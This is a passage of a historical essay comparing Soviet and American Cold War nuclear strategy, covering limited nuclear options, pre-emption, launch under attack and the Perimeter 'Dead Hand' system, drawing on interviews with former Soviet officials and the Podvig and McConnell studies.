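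American planning did not become less ambitious at parity, either. SIOP-63, which shaped American plans until the mid-1970s, offered as many as 4,000 courses of action. Both countries also kept the option of striking pre-emptively. Graben describes one of the last American plans of the Cold War, which listed 50,000 targets and required the ability to hit 5,400 of them with about 3,800 weapons after the United States absorbed a first strike. He concludes that throughout the Cold War both governments sought security by preparing to fight a nuclear war, whatever their civilian theorists said.

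Soviet analysts drew the same inference from American forces that Team B had drawn from Soviet ones. Almost all of Hines's Soviet witnesses said they had thought the United States was preparing for a first strike. They cited the accuracy of its new missiles, the light protection of its silos and its refusal to promise not to use nuclear weapons first. This reasoning leads each side to conclude that the other means to fight and win a nuclear war.

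Historians can read parts of the American plan, including target counts, but for the Soviet plan they rely on the memories of a few retired officers. Nobody can yet compare the two target lists, and more interviews would not make that possible.

### Which differences were real

From about 1972, and probably earlier, Soviet political leaders did not expect to win a nuclear war. Time's *Soviet nuclear strategy has aroused U.S. suspicions* noted that Brezhnev had publicly called nuclear war "unwinnable" and "madness". American sceptics could reasonably suspect propaganda, but if Danilevich's account of the exercise is even roughly accurate, Brezhnev meant it. Some General Staff officers seem to have thought until around 1980 that victory, or at least survival, was possible. The claim that Soviet leaders expected to win may be best supported for the early 1960s. Danilevich was serving with Soviet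 troops abroad during the Cuban missile crisis and was certain that war would begin within a day. He thought that the leadership could well have used nuclear weapons under Khrushchev but had become afraid to under Brezhnev.

This sequence fits structural convergence reasonably well. Belief in victory declined as American and Soviet warheads accumulated, as a theory based on shared technology predicts. The decline also depended on learning, because Soviet modellers had to work out what the warheads would do and someone had to tell Brezhnev the results. Soviet leaders learned this from their own analysts, and the interviews contain little evidence that they took it from American strategists.

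The official insistence on victory was a real difference, and it had practical effects. McNamara could tell the American public that a nuclear war would destroy both countries, but a Soviet general could not say in print that socialism would fail to survive one, and his own institution altered its models to avoid saying so even in secret. As a result, Soviet officers planned for several years with casualty figures that their superiors had reason to know were too low. It is less clear that *strategic* culture was responsible for this insistence. Ermarth and Tsygichko both traced the belief to the ruling party's ideology, which dated from 1917 and concerned the party's right to govern. Gray would count this as culture, but Johnston's objection applies, because the party's need for legitimacy is enough to explain the behaviour.

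The shelters and the effort to limit damage are better evidence for an inherited outlook. By 1978, Ermarth noted, Americans had shown relatively little interest in civil defence for about fifteen years, while Soviet leaders kept funding it even though they knew just as well what the weapons could do. A country that had lost millions of people to invaders might well refuse to leave its population undefended, however poor the odds. The funding might also have continued because officials in a large civil defence organisation wanted to preserve it.

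Team B's most durable point was its objection to the American habit of treating deterrence and preparation for war as alternatives. Hines's witnesses support it. General Vladimir Dvorkin, who directed the research institute of the Strategic Rocket Forces, told him that Soviet officers spoke of "not allowing" the United States to believe that it could attack without suffering a devastating reply, rather than using the Russian word for deterrence to describe their own doctrine. They thought that forces able to fight a nuclear war would prevent one, and they built such forces while doubting that anyone could win. American officers who worked on the SIOP would have agreed with most of this.

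## Limited nuclear war: American plans and the Soviet response

The United States had promised to defend its NATO allies in Europe, but many American officials doubted that conventional forces could stop a Soviet invasion. In the 1950s they threatened to answer an invasion with an all-out nuclear strike on the Soviet Union. That threat lost credibility once Soviet missiles could reach American cities, because carrying it out would have sacrificed those cities for European ones. The Soviet Union did not share this problem. American officials therefore looked for smaller nuclear strikes that a president might plausibly order. Snyder developed the idea of strategic culture to predict how the Soviet Union would respond to such strikes, so this case should favour the theory if any does.

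### The American case for smaller strikes

This reasoning predated the doctrine that made it famous. *The Interacting Evolution of Soviet and American Military Doctrines* (1980), by James McConnell of the Center for Naval Analyses, which did research for the US Navy, dates it to 1961. That year the Kennedy administration decided that the interests at stake in Europe could not justify an all-out war. McConnell calls the administration's first strategy "flexible escalation". NATO would meet a small Soviet attack with conventional forces and a massive one with nuclear strikes on military targets. Soviet leaders would then have to decide whether to start destroying cities, and no conquest in Europe would be worth the American retaliation. McNamara gave the fullest statement of this strategy in a speech at Ann Arbor, Michigan, in June 1962.

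Official interest soon faded. A review of the intelligence persuaded the administration that NATO could, with a little more effort, hold its own in a conventional war, and McConnell argues that this removed the main reason for wanting limited nuclear strikes. He blames the earlier pessimism on American strategic culture, which still held the 1950s belief that matching the Soviet army was hopeless.

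Limited options returned in January 1974, when James Schlesinger, by then Secretary of Defense, announced what the press called the Schlesinger doctrine. The Nixon administration set out the policy in a secret directive, National Security Decision Memorandum 242 (NSDM-242). Earlier plans had consisted mostly of very large attacks, but Schlesinger wanted a range of smaller strikes on purely military targets, suited to different Soviet moves. The United States would keep enough weapons in reserve to destroy Soviet cities later, which would give Moscow a reason to stop and both governments time to negotiate. According to McConnell, Schlesinger was also reacting to Soviet tests of missiles with several warheads in the summer of 1973.

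The plan depended on Soviet restraint, and Schlesinger knew that he could not count on it. Burr and Savranskaya report that he later argued limited options would deter Soviet leaders even if they refused to believe that a nuclear war could stay limited, because they would expect a small American strike to lead to a general war. This is a reasonable argument about preventing a war, but it is much less reassuring about what happens after the first missiles land, since a leader who expects a general war has a strong reason to fire everything he has.

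### PD-59 and the Soviet leadership

On 25 July 1980, President Carter replaced NSDM-242 with Presidential Directive 59 (PD-59), which included plans for an extended nuclear war. Harold Brown, his Secretary of Defense, told Hines that its selective targeting threatened what Soviet leaders valued most. He thought they cared first about their own survival and power, then about the Soviet social and economic system, and then about their hold on Eastern Europe and the rest of the empire. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, said PD-59 was designed to give the United States a war-fighting capability, while the government kept professing that it relied on the certainty of mutual destruction.

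Brown's main precaution for keeping a war limited was to put the Soviet leaders far down the target list, because the Americans would need someone in Moscow to negotiate with. The list was secret, but press accounts based on leaks suggested that the United States would attack the Soviet leadership and its command posts early in a war, and Soviet planners read the directive as preparation for such a strike. General Danilevich of the General Staff said that he and his colleagues had regarded both Schlesinger's and Brown's statements as provocations. He also described a "decapitation strike", apparently as an American idea, in which nuclear bursts in the air would disable the electronics of the Soviet control system.

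### What Snyder and Gray expected

Snyder, writing in 1977 between the two directives, predicted that Soviet decision-makers might not observe American ideas of mutual restraint in choosing targets and weapons. A president might attack three airfields, spare every city and expect an equally restrained reply. But the Soviet officers advising on that reply would have learned a doctrine that did not treat nuclear strikes as messages. Hines's witnesses said that the officers who had fought in the Second World War were determined never again to leave the initiative to an enemy.

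Friedman and Gray (1979), in *Soviet Theater Nuclear Forces*, went further. They thought Soviet leaders would very probably fight on for victory and ignore Western attempts to bargain, a view Gray repeated in 1981. They conceded that Soviet political leaders might suddenly become keen to limit a war once it had started, but considered this improbable because Soviet war plans were rigid and the political system discouraged initiative. Strauch (1976), in *Information and Perception in Limited Strategic Conflict*, also doubted Soviet flexibility, but more for organisational reasons. He expected a collective leadership to be more stable and conservative than an American president and to cope less well with surprises.

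Snyder said only that Soviet leaders *might* not show restraint, and no peacetime record can disprove that. Friedman and Gray's account is easier to test. Evidence that Soviet planners had prepared limited replies and thought about how to negotiate during a nuclear war would seriously weaken it.

### The threat and the studies behind it

The public Soviet position was that any use of nuclear weapons would bring a massive response. Until 1975 or 1976, Marshal Grechko, the Defence Minister, rejected every variant of limited use and said the Soviet Union would answer even a battlefield weapon, fired anywhere, with its full nuclear force.

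Danilevich explained this policy, known as "all against any", mainly by geography. A limited nuclear war would be fought in Europe and the European part of the Soviet Union, while the United States stayed out of range of the short-range weapons both sides would be using. The General Staff wanted to frighten the Americans into realising that they would not be spared. Danilevich suspected that Soviet leaders would have paused before carrying out the threat to ask whether they needed to and whether they could.

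Despite the threat, the General Staff was changing its main scenario for a major war, which had consisted of two periods: a massive nuclear exchange, then land and sea operations to exploit the results. From about 1976 it gradually adopted a scenario with four periods: conventional operations, limited nuclear strikes, unlimited nuclear strikes and a concluding period.

From 1978, according to Hines, the staff debated whether to answer a limited American strike in kind or with a larger one. Danilevich recalled scenarios in which the Soviet Union answered 20 strikes with 15 and others in which it answered 15 with 30. (Hines's summary combines these into a choice between 15 and 30 strikes in reply to 20.) The preferred answer was an equal number of strikes on similar targets. Danilevich explained that if the Soviets used fewer weapons, the Americans might do the same, whereas a larger reply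 would lead to escalation. Schlesinger had hoped that Soviet leaders would reason in much the same way.

In one of Danilevich's example scenarios, the enemy hit Soviet troops with five weapons, German cities with three and the Soviet border city of Brest with one. Soviet leaders would meet, send a warning to the American president and then strike back. The usual targets were troop formations, airfields, control centres and missile fields. Planners generally spared cities, though some were hit when an exchange grew towards 100 warheads. Meanwhile the two governments would exchange statements and try to stop the escalation. In 1979 the General Staff also began to study whether it could open negotiations after a first nuclear exchange in Europe. In a report published that December, Friedman and Gray had expected almost the opposite.

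Hines describes a Soviet plan, which he attributes to Danilevich, for a package of eight missiles, six for Europe and two for the continental United States, so that the Americans could not fight a nuclear war entirely on other countries' territory. But in a taped interview, Danilevich said he could not remember an exercise in which the Soviets had worked out a strike on American territory, because the simulated American strikes had never hit the Soviet Union first. The package may have existed only on paper. According to Hines, Danilevich admitted that the officers closest to this planning did not know whether they could carry it out or how it would turn out.

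Danilevich was also inconsistent about dates. In September 1992 he dated the new scheme of war phases to 1976 or 1977, then almost immediately said that the staff had documented it between 1974 and 1976. In other interviews he said that the General Staff began to contemplate limited nuclear use in 1979, and that official policy rejected it until 1980. Most likely the idea entered staff work in the second half of the 1970s and official documents in the early 1980s. It therefore came after Schlesinger's announcement, but probably also after Grechko's death in the spring of 1976. Danilevich connected the limited options with Grechko's replacement by Dmitrii Ustinov, the rise of Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the new Chief of the General Staff, and changes in the weapons themselves.

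### How far up the idea went

None of these scenarios became a war plan. Danilevich said the actual plans involved only massive nuclear use, in one region or worldwide, and that the leadership would have had to improvise anything smaller. He doubted that detailed planning was possible, since the staff might develop 1,000 scenarios and then face the 1,001st. He called the political messages the two sides exchanged in the exercises "a game, a theater."

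Many people who might have had to carry out a limited strike did not know about the game. General Dvorkin said that to his knowledge the research institute of the Strategic Rocket Forces never examined selective strikes. General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former first deputy chief of staff of those forces, denied that they had planned or exercised any. These statements could both be consistent with Danilevich's account, because the strategic exercises took place at the central command posts with only four people at the controls: the Defence Minister, the Chief of the General Staff, the head of its operations directorate and Danilevich. The equipment allowed limited strikes. General Makhmut Gareev, who was responsible for training in the General Staff, said that in the early 1970s the country had replaced an "all or nothing" control system with one that could launch missiles from individual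 sites.

The testimony of Vitalii Kataev, the Central Committee official, is stronger evidence against the view that Soviet doctrine had changed. He attended several top-level meetings where participants discussed selective use, and he said that the party and military leaders there never accepted it, even for battlefield weapons. Danilevich, by contrast, said that in the early 1980s official documents accepted limited nuclear war and the General Staff planned options for the political leadership. The staff may have prepared options that the politicians never endorsed.

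Soviet political leaders were paying little attention in any case. Brezhnev stayed away from nuclear exercises after one frightened him in 1972, and Burr and Savranskaya write that he became inactive after a massive stroke in January 1976. According to Danilevich, Brezhnev's successor, Yuri Andropov, had no time for military technology and planning, and Andropov's successor, Konstantin Chernenko, did not deal with them at all. The lack of political approval from 1976 to 1985 may therefore owe more to the leaders' illness and lack of interest than to a Soviet tradition of thinking about war.

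In June 1993 Hines asked Kataev what these leaders would have done. Kataev began with the party's position that even a single warhead would bring a full response. Hines interrupted and asked him to suppose that the United States had fired three nuclear missiles at isolated military targets in Siberia and the Far East, with little damage to anything else, as Korobushin claimed the Americans had practised in the mid-1980s. He asked whether Brezhnev and the four men who decided security policy with him would really have launched the whole arsenal. Kataev stopped, stood up and struggled for an answer. After a long pause he said, "I just don't know."

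Kataev had worked closely with the top leadership for 18 years, so his uncertainty is probably the best evidence available on Snyder's prediction. It supports Snyder's warning that Washington could not rely on Soviet restraint, but it also weakens the claim that Soviet leaders were certain to launch an all-out response. Marshall told Hines that the Americans had had little evidence either way about how Moscow would react to a limited strike.

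### McConnell's case that Soviet views had changed

McConnell argued in 1980, using published Soviet writings, that Moscow had already adopted limited nuclear options. He thought that a country's capabilities influenced its choice of strategy so strongly that they would "drown out the noise generated by ideology". In his view the Soviet Union wanted the same range of options as the United States but could afford to develop them only one at a time. The timing followed the five-year economic plans. Moscow had an option for all-out war by the early 1960s, then added options for conventional local wars around 1965, limited intercontinental strikes around 1970 and possibly limited strikes within Europe around 1975.

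McConnell's main evidence was a change in wording. In the 1960s Soviet authors called American talk of limited strikes disinformation that concealed plans for an all-out attack, and wrote that any limited war would "inevitably" escalate. In the 1970s they took the American statements seriously and wrote only that a limited war "might" or "could easily" escalate. Two leading Soviet specialists wrote that it would "most likely" escalate quickly, and McConnell pointed out that Harold Brown had used the same words. A Colonel Rybkin even wrote in 1973 that "all the available nuclear weapons might not be used".

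McConnell also saw support for his way of reading Soviet texts in an earlier case. In the mid-1960s, Soviet writers stopped saying that a local war involving both superpowers would inevitably escalate and started saying that it could. Soon afterwards, Moscow began using its conventional forces to support clients in the Third World.

The interviews support McConnell's general outlook better than his chronology. He had noted that Leninism required the Soviet state to match every capability of its capitalist enemies, and Danilevich told Hines much the same about weapons. If so, Soviet ideology was a reason for the two arsenals to converge. McConnell dated the limited option to about 1970. He pointed to a 1972 article in which Grechko left war industry off a list of missile targets, though he cautioned that this revealed little about the exact degree of restraint. But according to Danilevich,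 Grechko still rejected any limited use at that time, and most Soviet targets in 1972 were not military. McConnell's sequence also looks doubtful. He thought limited intercontinental strikes came before limited strikes in Europe, whereas Gareev said the General Staff seriously considered limited use mainly in a regional war.

These mistakes came partly from his method. McConnell believed that Soviet authors disguised their own plans as descriptions of Western ones, so he could count an attack on an American idea as evidence that Moscow had adopted it. When Ustinov warned that a powerful counterstrike would "inevitably" follow a limited American attack, McConnell took "counterstrike" to suggest a reply in kind, though Ustinov could just as well have been making the usual threat.

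McConnell acknowledged that almost all American analysts disagreed with him and thought Moscow's public stance on limited options had not changed. Five years later, in *Shifts in Soviet Views on the Proper Focus of Military Development*, McConnell (1985) was still arguing against a widespread belief that Soviet doctrine had barely changed since the early 1960s. Warner (1989), in *Soviet Concepts and Capabilities for Limited Nuclear War*, took a position between the two. He found that Soviet writers were interested in limiting nuclear use but rejected the idea of a highly limited nuclear war, and that Soviet doctrine still strongly favoured pre-emption, especially in Europe. He added that Soviet weapons and tight central control would allow Moscow to restrain itself in many ways if it wanted to. Of the views published during the Cold War, Warner's is closest to what Hines heard from the people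 involved.

### Convergence, culture or bargaining?

The General Staff's studies were a limited form of convergence. Two American presidents approved limited nuclear options, while in the Soviet Union a few officers worked through similar scenarios without changing the war plans, and possibly without persuading a single politician. The two countries grew more alike in how their military staffs thought and in their technical ability to fire a few missiles at a time. If Danilevich described the Soviet war plans correctly, the two countries' plans remained different, which counts against the theory that plans become similar at parity. But the studies are also a problem for the cultural theory, because the officers who departed from Soviet tradition belonged to the General Staff, the group that was supposed to preserve it and pass it on.

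At least part of the change was learning. Danilevich said that for most of the 1970s the Soviets dismissed Western theories of controlled escalation as deception or as the work of academics with no grasp of reality. Then the General Staff became certain that enough Soviet weapons would survive an American first strike, and it came to understand better what an all-out war would do. These developments pushed it towards what he called "your concept of 'flexible response'", though it avoided the American term. They gave Soviet officers a reason to want smaller options, an idea the Americans had already supplied. The change came only a few years after Schlesinger's announcement, which is fast for beliefs that were supposed to be deeply rooted, although Snyder had allowed for slow change.

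The public Soviet denial of limited war contained both a forecast and a threat. The forecast was that a nuclear war would not stay limited, and Soviet officers seem to have believed it. Students at the General Staff Academy heard in secret lectures that a limited phase would not last long, and planners gave it several days at most. On the American side, Brown also expected rapid escalation.

Moscow's threat of a massive response was mostly a bargaining tactic. Danilevich and Kataev both said that its purpose was deterrence. Kataev added that the Politburo would have faced a very difficult decision if NATO had fired between 7 and 20 battlefield weapons, which implies that a massive response was not settled policy. Nathan Leites, an American specialist whom Hines quotes, had suspected that Soviet leaders might talk about all-or-nothing war in peacetime but adopt a more controlled approach once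 fighting began.

Geography and the balance of forces are enough to explain why Moscow chose this tactic. A limited nuclear war looked worse to people who lived on the battlefield than to people an ocean away. Friedman and Gray thought that West European governments might drop out of a war rather than let it turn nuclear on their own densely populated territory. Those governments had neither Soviet history nor Soviet institutions. Brown added that the Soviet Union, with its stronger conventional forces, had little need for limited nuclear options. In 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, Danilevich said that the ideas of selective and warning strikes were coming back.

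The best remaining evidence for the cultural explanation is that the General Staff never rehearsed starting a limited nuclear exchange, and that Gareev rejected the series of matching strikes he believed NATO commanders had in mind. Soviet officers may have disliked such exchanges because they were trained to seize and keep the initiative. But an army that expected to win a conventional war in Europe had no reason to start a nuclear one, whatever its officers had been taught.

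## Pre-emption, launch under attack and automatic retaliation

In the 1960s Soviet planners expected to pre-empt an American nuclear attack. During the 1970s they prepared to retaliate instead, and around 1980 they renounced pre-emption. Former officials explained the original policy in two ways. Some spoke of June 1941, when the German invasion caught the Soviet army unprepared, and of being determined never again to wait for an attack. Others said that Soviet missiles took hours to prepare for launch and stood in such weak silos that hardly any would have survived an American strike. The timing of the change helps to test these explanations, since a policy based on the memory of 1941 should have outlasted the technical problems.

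### Slow missiles and weak silos

General Danilevich told Hines that in the 1960s Soviet crews needed five to six hours to fuel a missile and another two to three to attach its warhead. An American missile could arrive in half an hour. Crews could fuel missiles ahead of time, but missiles in the earliest silos could stay fuelled for only two days before crews had to drain and overhaul them. A commander who fuelled his missiles early in a crisis had to use them or stand them down within those two days. The next generation of missiles could stay fuelled for six months.

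The silos gave little protection. Between 1964 and 1966 the General Staff tested them at the Semipalatinsk test site in Kazakhstan by setting off conventional explosives in the ground near silos with missiles inside. Tsygichko, who worked on the tests, said that in some kinds of ground an explosion a kilometre away could push a silo three metres out of the earth. If two silos were less than two kilometres apart, one warhead would typically disable the missiles in both.

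The General Staff assumed that American scientists had run similar tests and knew the danger, so it took the lightly protected American silos, which stood close together in satellite photographs, as a sign of a planned first strike. But according to Kataev, American silos of the late 1960s could withstand ten times the pressure that Soviet ones could. By the General Staff's own reasoning, the Soviet missiles were even more obviously first-strike weapons. Pavel Podvig agrees in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) that keeping the vulnerable force of the 1960s would have restricted the Soviet Union to a first-strike posture.

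It is less clear that anyone had chosen this posture. Danilevich said that Soviet doctrine in the 1960s prescribed pre-emption. According to Podvig's website, the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2019), planners largely left the matter to circumstances, and some scenarios may have allowed for a pre-emptive attack. Burr and Savranskaya write that pre-emption never entered official doctrine, and that Prime Minister Kosygin opposed it so strongly that he forbade officials to discuss it. These accounts can mostly be reconciled, because a military staff that saw no way to retaliate would plan to strike first whether or not a politician had approved the idea.

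### Grechko and June 1941

Marshal Grechko, the Defence Minister from 1967 to 1976, was the strongest opponent of waiting for an attack before launching. He reportedly said that the supporters of retaliation would repeat the mistakes of 1941 by waiting to be struck on the head. Other veterans felt the same, but Grechko had the authority to act on this view. He refused to let builders strengthen silos beyond the existing 2 kilograms per square centimetre (about 28 pounds per square inch, or psi), and in 1968 he cancelled a mobile missile that would have been hard for the Americans to find.

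The evidence about Grechko's motives comes mainly from his opponents. Mozzhorin, the missile institute director who reported the remark about 1941, had fought the Defence Ministry for years over stronger silos. General Igor Illarionov, who gave the account of what Grechko blocked, worked for almost 20 years as an aide to Ustinov, Grechko's rival and eventual successor. Some of these decisions also had other reasons. The mobile missile had exploded in a test in 1968, which might have ended the programme under any minister. And the Defence Ministry had resisted stronger silos before Grechko took over. At a meeting in 1966, a deputy minister objected that the same money would buy 72 more launchers.

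Grechko's opponents had lived through 1941 too, which is a bigger problem for the cultural explanation. Ustinov had run Soviet arms production during the war and Brezhnev had served at the front as a political officer, yet both supported stronger silos, so the same memory could support either policy. The memory of a surprise attack also doesn't distinguish the two countries very well, because the Americans had suffered one at Pearl Harbor the same year.

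### One warhead against one silo

The technical case for pre-emption depends on how many missiles would survive an attack. A standard formula gives the chance P that one warhead destroys one silo:

P = 1 − 0.5^((R ÷ C)²)

R is the lethal radius, the distance within which the explosion destroys the silo. C is the median miss distance, so half the warheads land within that distance of the target. If the two are equal, the chance of destroying the silo is 50 percent. Accuracy matters more than explosive power in this formula, because halving the miss distance has the same effect as doubling the lethal radius, which would take a warhead about eight times as powerful.

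The inputs below are illustrative, and the last two columns assume an attack on 1,000 silos with perfectly reliable missiles. The final column also assumes that the first explosion does not disturb the second warhead, though it might.

| Miss distance (km) | Lethal radius (km) | Chance of destroying one silo | Silos surviving, one warhead each | Silos surviving, two warheads each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
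| 0.2 | 0.3 | 79% | about 210 | about 40 |
| 0.2 | 0.15 | 32% | about 680 | about 460 |

The difference between the two rows comes from silo strength. A government with weak silos loses 79 percent of its missiles if it waits for the attack, so it has a powerful reason to fire them before the enemy's warheads arrive. If its silos are strong enough to halve the lethal radius, it keeps about two-thirds of its missiles and can wait until after the attack to fire.

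The attacker's incentive also depends on how many warheads each missile carries. Suppose both sides have 1,000 missiles with one warhead each. An attacker with the better odds would use all its missiles to destroy 790, leaving the victim with 210. If each missile carries ten warheads, the attacker needs only 100 missiles to do the same damage and has 900 left. A first strike can therefore look advantageous if only missiles are counted. But the victim's surviving missiles would carry 2,100 warheads, enough to destroy the attacker's cities, and it would probably have submarines as well.

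Small errors in these inputs can have large political effects. Podvig used papers kept by Kataev to compare American estimates of Soviet missile accuracy with Soviet test results. American intelligence estimated a miss distance of 220–280 metres for the improved missiles that entered service from 1979, while Soviet planners put it at 350–400 metres. With the illustrative lethal radius of 300 metres, the American figures give a 55–72 percent chance of destroying a silo, and the Soviet figures give 32–40 percent.

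The two countries also disagreed about what counted as destroying a silo. Soviet analysts considered it destroyed if its missile could not be launched within a few hours, for instance because the door had jammed. American analysts required permanent damage that a satellite could see. Soviet calculations therefore used a larger lethal radius for the same explosion. If that radius was a kilometre, as the Semipalatinsk tests suggested for some silos, a warhead with a miss distance of 0.4 km would disable the silo almost 99 percent of the time. Officers who believed such figures had good reason to doubt that they could retaliate.

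### The Defence Council meeting of July 1969

In July 1969 Brezhnev chaired an enlarged meeting of the Defence Council near Yalta, with 50 to 60 officers, ministers, designers and scientists. They met to set guidelines for 15 years of weapons production and to choose between two new missiles. Vladimir Chelomei's design, almost certainly the one that NATO called the SS-19, carried six warheads. Mikhail Iangel's, presumably the SS-17, carried four but could better survive an attack. Grechko and the operational commanders wanted Chelomei's design, while Ustinov, Mozzhorin and most of the chief designers preferred Iangel's.

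Mstislav Keldysh, a mathematician who headed the Academy of Sciences and advised Brezhnev on strategy, said the council first had to decide whether the country meant to strike first or second. He argued for an effective second strike, which would deter the Americans from attacking. Brezhnev asked him and Ustinov to draft a decision. The council ordered both designers' missiles, but it also adopted Keldysh's requirements for weapons that could survive an attack. Illarionov thought these requirements were in practice a military doctrine. When an official came to Grechko's country house for his signature, the minister left by the back door and stayed away for several hours.

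Illarionov said that Brezhnev favoured retaliation partly because it would give the Politburo more time to deliberate in a crisis, and he did not want sole responsibility for ordering a launch. This motive had little to do with Russian history or missile technology.

### Firing under attack or riding it out

Hines believed that the 1969 decision led to a policy of launch under attack, which Soviet officers called a "retaliatory-meeting strike" because the two sides' missiles would pass each other in the air. By the mid-1970s a Soviet missile could leave its silo about a minute after receiving the order, compared with 20 to 30 minutes for the first generation. An order from Moscow could reach every launch site in 13 seconds. The Voroshilov lectures of 1973 to 1975 ruled out intercontinental pre-emption. They taught that the warning system should alert the high command within three to four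 minutes, leaving time to fire before the American warheads landed.

Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, disputes this chronology. He says that a government commission considered firing on warning but recommended riding out the attack and then retaliating. The leadership could wait because American missiles of the 1970s were not accurate enough to disarm the Soviet Union. It also had little choice, because the Soviet Union had no radars near the United States and would have detected the missiles too late to leave much time for a decision. Soviet warning satellites began limited operation in 1978 and became fully operational in 1982. In Podvig's account, the country began preparing to fire during an attack only in the early 1980s, and even then the leadership expected to wait for the first nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

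The lectures are better evidence of what future commanders learned, but Podvig is more convincing about what their equipment could do. Officers in 1974 were probably studying a procedure that their forces could not yet carry out reliably.

According to Podvig's reconstruction of the later launch procedure, the launch system was physically unable in peacetime to carry out an order to fire. If the warning system raised a credible alarm, the duty officer at the General Staff would set up a conference call between the General Secretary, the Defence Minister and the Chief of the General Staff. They could then send a "preliminary command", which connected the system but did not launch any missiles. The General Staff would wait for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions, before the leaders decided whether to fire.

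On the night of 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites falsely reported several missile launches from the United States. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false and told his superiors so. Popular accounts credit him with preventing a nuclear war. If Podvig is right about the procedure, a mistake by Petrov might have led to a preliminary command, but the General Staff would then have waited for explosions, and there would have been none. The danger was greater if Hines is right that the military preferred to fire before the warheads landed.

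### How complete was the renunciation?

Danilevich said that the Soviet Union had renounced pre-emption by 1980, because both arsenals had grown and Soviet leaders better understood what nuclear war would do. Several other witnesses doubted that the military ever gave it up. The most emphatic was Viktor Surikov, a former deputy director of Mozzhorin's institute. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) records his view that the basic Soviet posture was pre-emption, since nobody who really knew the system trusted it to survive an attack and respond effectively.

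He may have had in mind figures like those of Aleksei Kalashnikov, who chaired a scientific committee of the Strategic Rocket Forces. Kalashnikov calculated that after a full-scale attack the country could launch only 2 percent of its missiles. The rocket forces' institute estimated 10 percent. Communications were a large part of the problem, and Kalashnikov complained that a single military cable connected Moscow with the Far East. For a force of 1,400 missiles, these estimates mean 28 or 140 launches. Podvig estimates that about 300 Soviet missiles would have survived an American strike in 1979. The estimates may not refer to the same year, but the gap suggests that many missiles would have survived in their silos but received no order to fire.

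Even 28 missiles could have carried more than 100 warheads, enough to destroy the largest American cities. Some Soviet planners were content with retaliation on roughly that scale. In a document that Podvig cites, they assumed that only 15 percent of mobile launchers would survive and that these could destroy 80 targets in the United States. An officer could see 2 percent as a disaster or as an adequate deterrent, depending on what he thought his missiles were for. Grechko wanted to destroy the enemy's arsenal before it could hurt the Soviet Union, which retaliation could not do.

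Marshal Akhromeev told Hines and colleagues in 1991 that pre-emption had not been technically possible until very recently, and that leaders would have taken so long to decide that they would have ended up retaliating anyway. If so, the Soviets gave up little when they dropped pre-emption in 1980. Yet in the early 1980s Ustinov, the defense minister, was still interested enough to ask the rocket forces' institute to model an attack on American silos by missiles flying on a low, fast path. The institute found that the flatter path would make the missiles too inaccurate and unreliable, and it advised against planning for such a strike. The request does not show that pre-emption was still policy, because a minister may commission a study of something he has no intention of doing.

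War on the Rocks' *Revelations about Russia's Nuclear Deterrence Policy* describes a renewed debate over pre-emption among Russian leaders in 2010. Advocates, including Nikolai Patrushev, the secretary of the security council, saw it as an answer to new American long-range conventional weapons. General Viktor Esin, a former chief of staff of the rocket forces, did not consider it a credible response to those weapons. Since 2020 Russia's published doctrine has also allowed nuclear use in response to reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way. Podvig cautions that this may be more a warning to an attacker than a description of the actual procedure.

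### The American pre-emptive option

The United States kept a pre-emptive option in its own war plan throughout these years. Burr and Savranskaya quote a definition from the history of SIOP-63 that covered a launch in response to "unequivocal strategic warning of impending Sino-Soviet attack". The idea would have been familiar to Soviet generals of the 1960s. In a crisis, leaders on both sides would have had to judge the other side's intentions from ambiguous signs.

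Pre-emption appealed to the Americans because it offered a chance to limit the damage by destroying Soviet weapons on the ground. The technical reasons for Soviet pre-emption cannot explain the American version. American silos were stronger, and by the late 1960s the main American missiles used solid fuel, so they needed no fuelling before launch. Surikov told Hines that American analysts had found a tremendous difference between the damage to the United States after a successful pre-emptive strike and the damage after a simultaneous exchange. He added that Hines was either ignorant or lying if he denied it. Hines conceded that the Americans had done such analysis.

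In public, American officials usually played down launch on warning. They preferred to speak of retaliating after an attack, which the Carnegie Endowment (2015) notes would leave more time to work out what had happened. According to a National Security Archive record of the early arms talks, the Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, raised the subject of launch on warning. The American side said that neither country should feel compelled to rely on it, but the Soviets pointed out that Defense Secretary Melvin Laird had just acknowledged that the administration had considered such a policy.

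### Command missiles and the Dead Hand

An enemy can also prevent retaliation by killing the leaders or cutting their communications. The American Emergency Rocket Communications System put radio transmitters on a few missiles, which would broadcast the launch order to surviving crews from high above the earth if other channels failed. The Soviet Union built a similar system, Perimeter. Its command missiles, kept in hardened silos, could send the order directly to other missiles, bypassing the crews and headquarters in between.

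The *Dead Hand* was an automatic trigger for these command missiles. In a crisis, the leaders would unblock it. If sensors then detected the light, radiation, ground shock or change in air density from a nuclear attack, it would launch the command missiles without any further human decision. Many accounts treat the trigger and the command missile system as the same thing, which has made the evidence look more contradictory than it is. The dispute is about the trigger, since nobody seriously doubts that the Soviet Union deployed the command missiles.

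Kataev and General Korobushin told Hines that the trigger was still in service. Danilevich said that the Soviets had explored such a system, found it too dangerous and unreliable, and stopped work. Surikov said that he and his subordinates had designed it, and that Mozzhorin and the Central Committee secretary for military industry had approved it. He said that Marshal Akhromeev then rejected it on Korobushin's advice. If Surikov was right, Korobushin had advised against the system that he later told Hines was in service. Hines concluded that the Soviets had probably designed the trigger and possibly built a prototype, but that its deployment was uncertain.

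Soon after these interviews, the American analyst Bruce Blair (1993) published the best-known case that the system was real and automatic. He pointed to a test on 13 November 1984, when American intelligence tracked two Soviet long-range missiles launched 40 minutes apart. In his account, the Soviets were exercising a system that could launch thousands of warheads if the top commanders were dead. The test is good evidence that a command missile could set off another launch, but weak evidence that the trigger was automatic, because outside observers could not tell whether a person or a sensor had started the sequence.

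A more useful source is a 1985 Soviet document in which Oleg Belyakov, the head of the Central Committee's military industry department, complained that officials had neglected a proposal for a fully automated retaliatory system, which the top command would switch on in a crisis. This is almost exactly the system Korobushin described, and Belyakov would probably not have asked for it if the Soviet Union already had it. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006), which reproduces the document, points out that he also wanted to notify the adversary. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, a Soviet doomsday machine fails to deter an attack because Moscow has not yet announced it.

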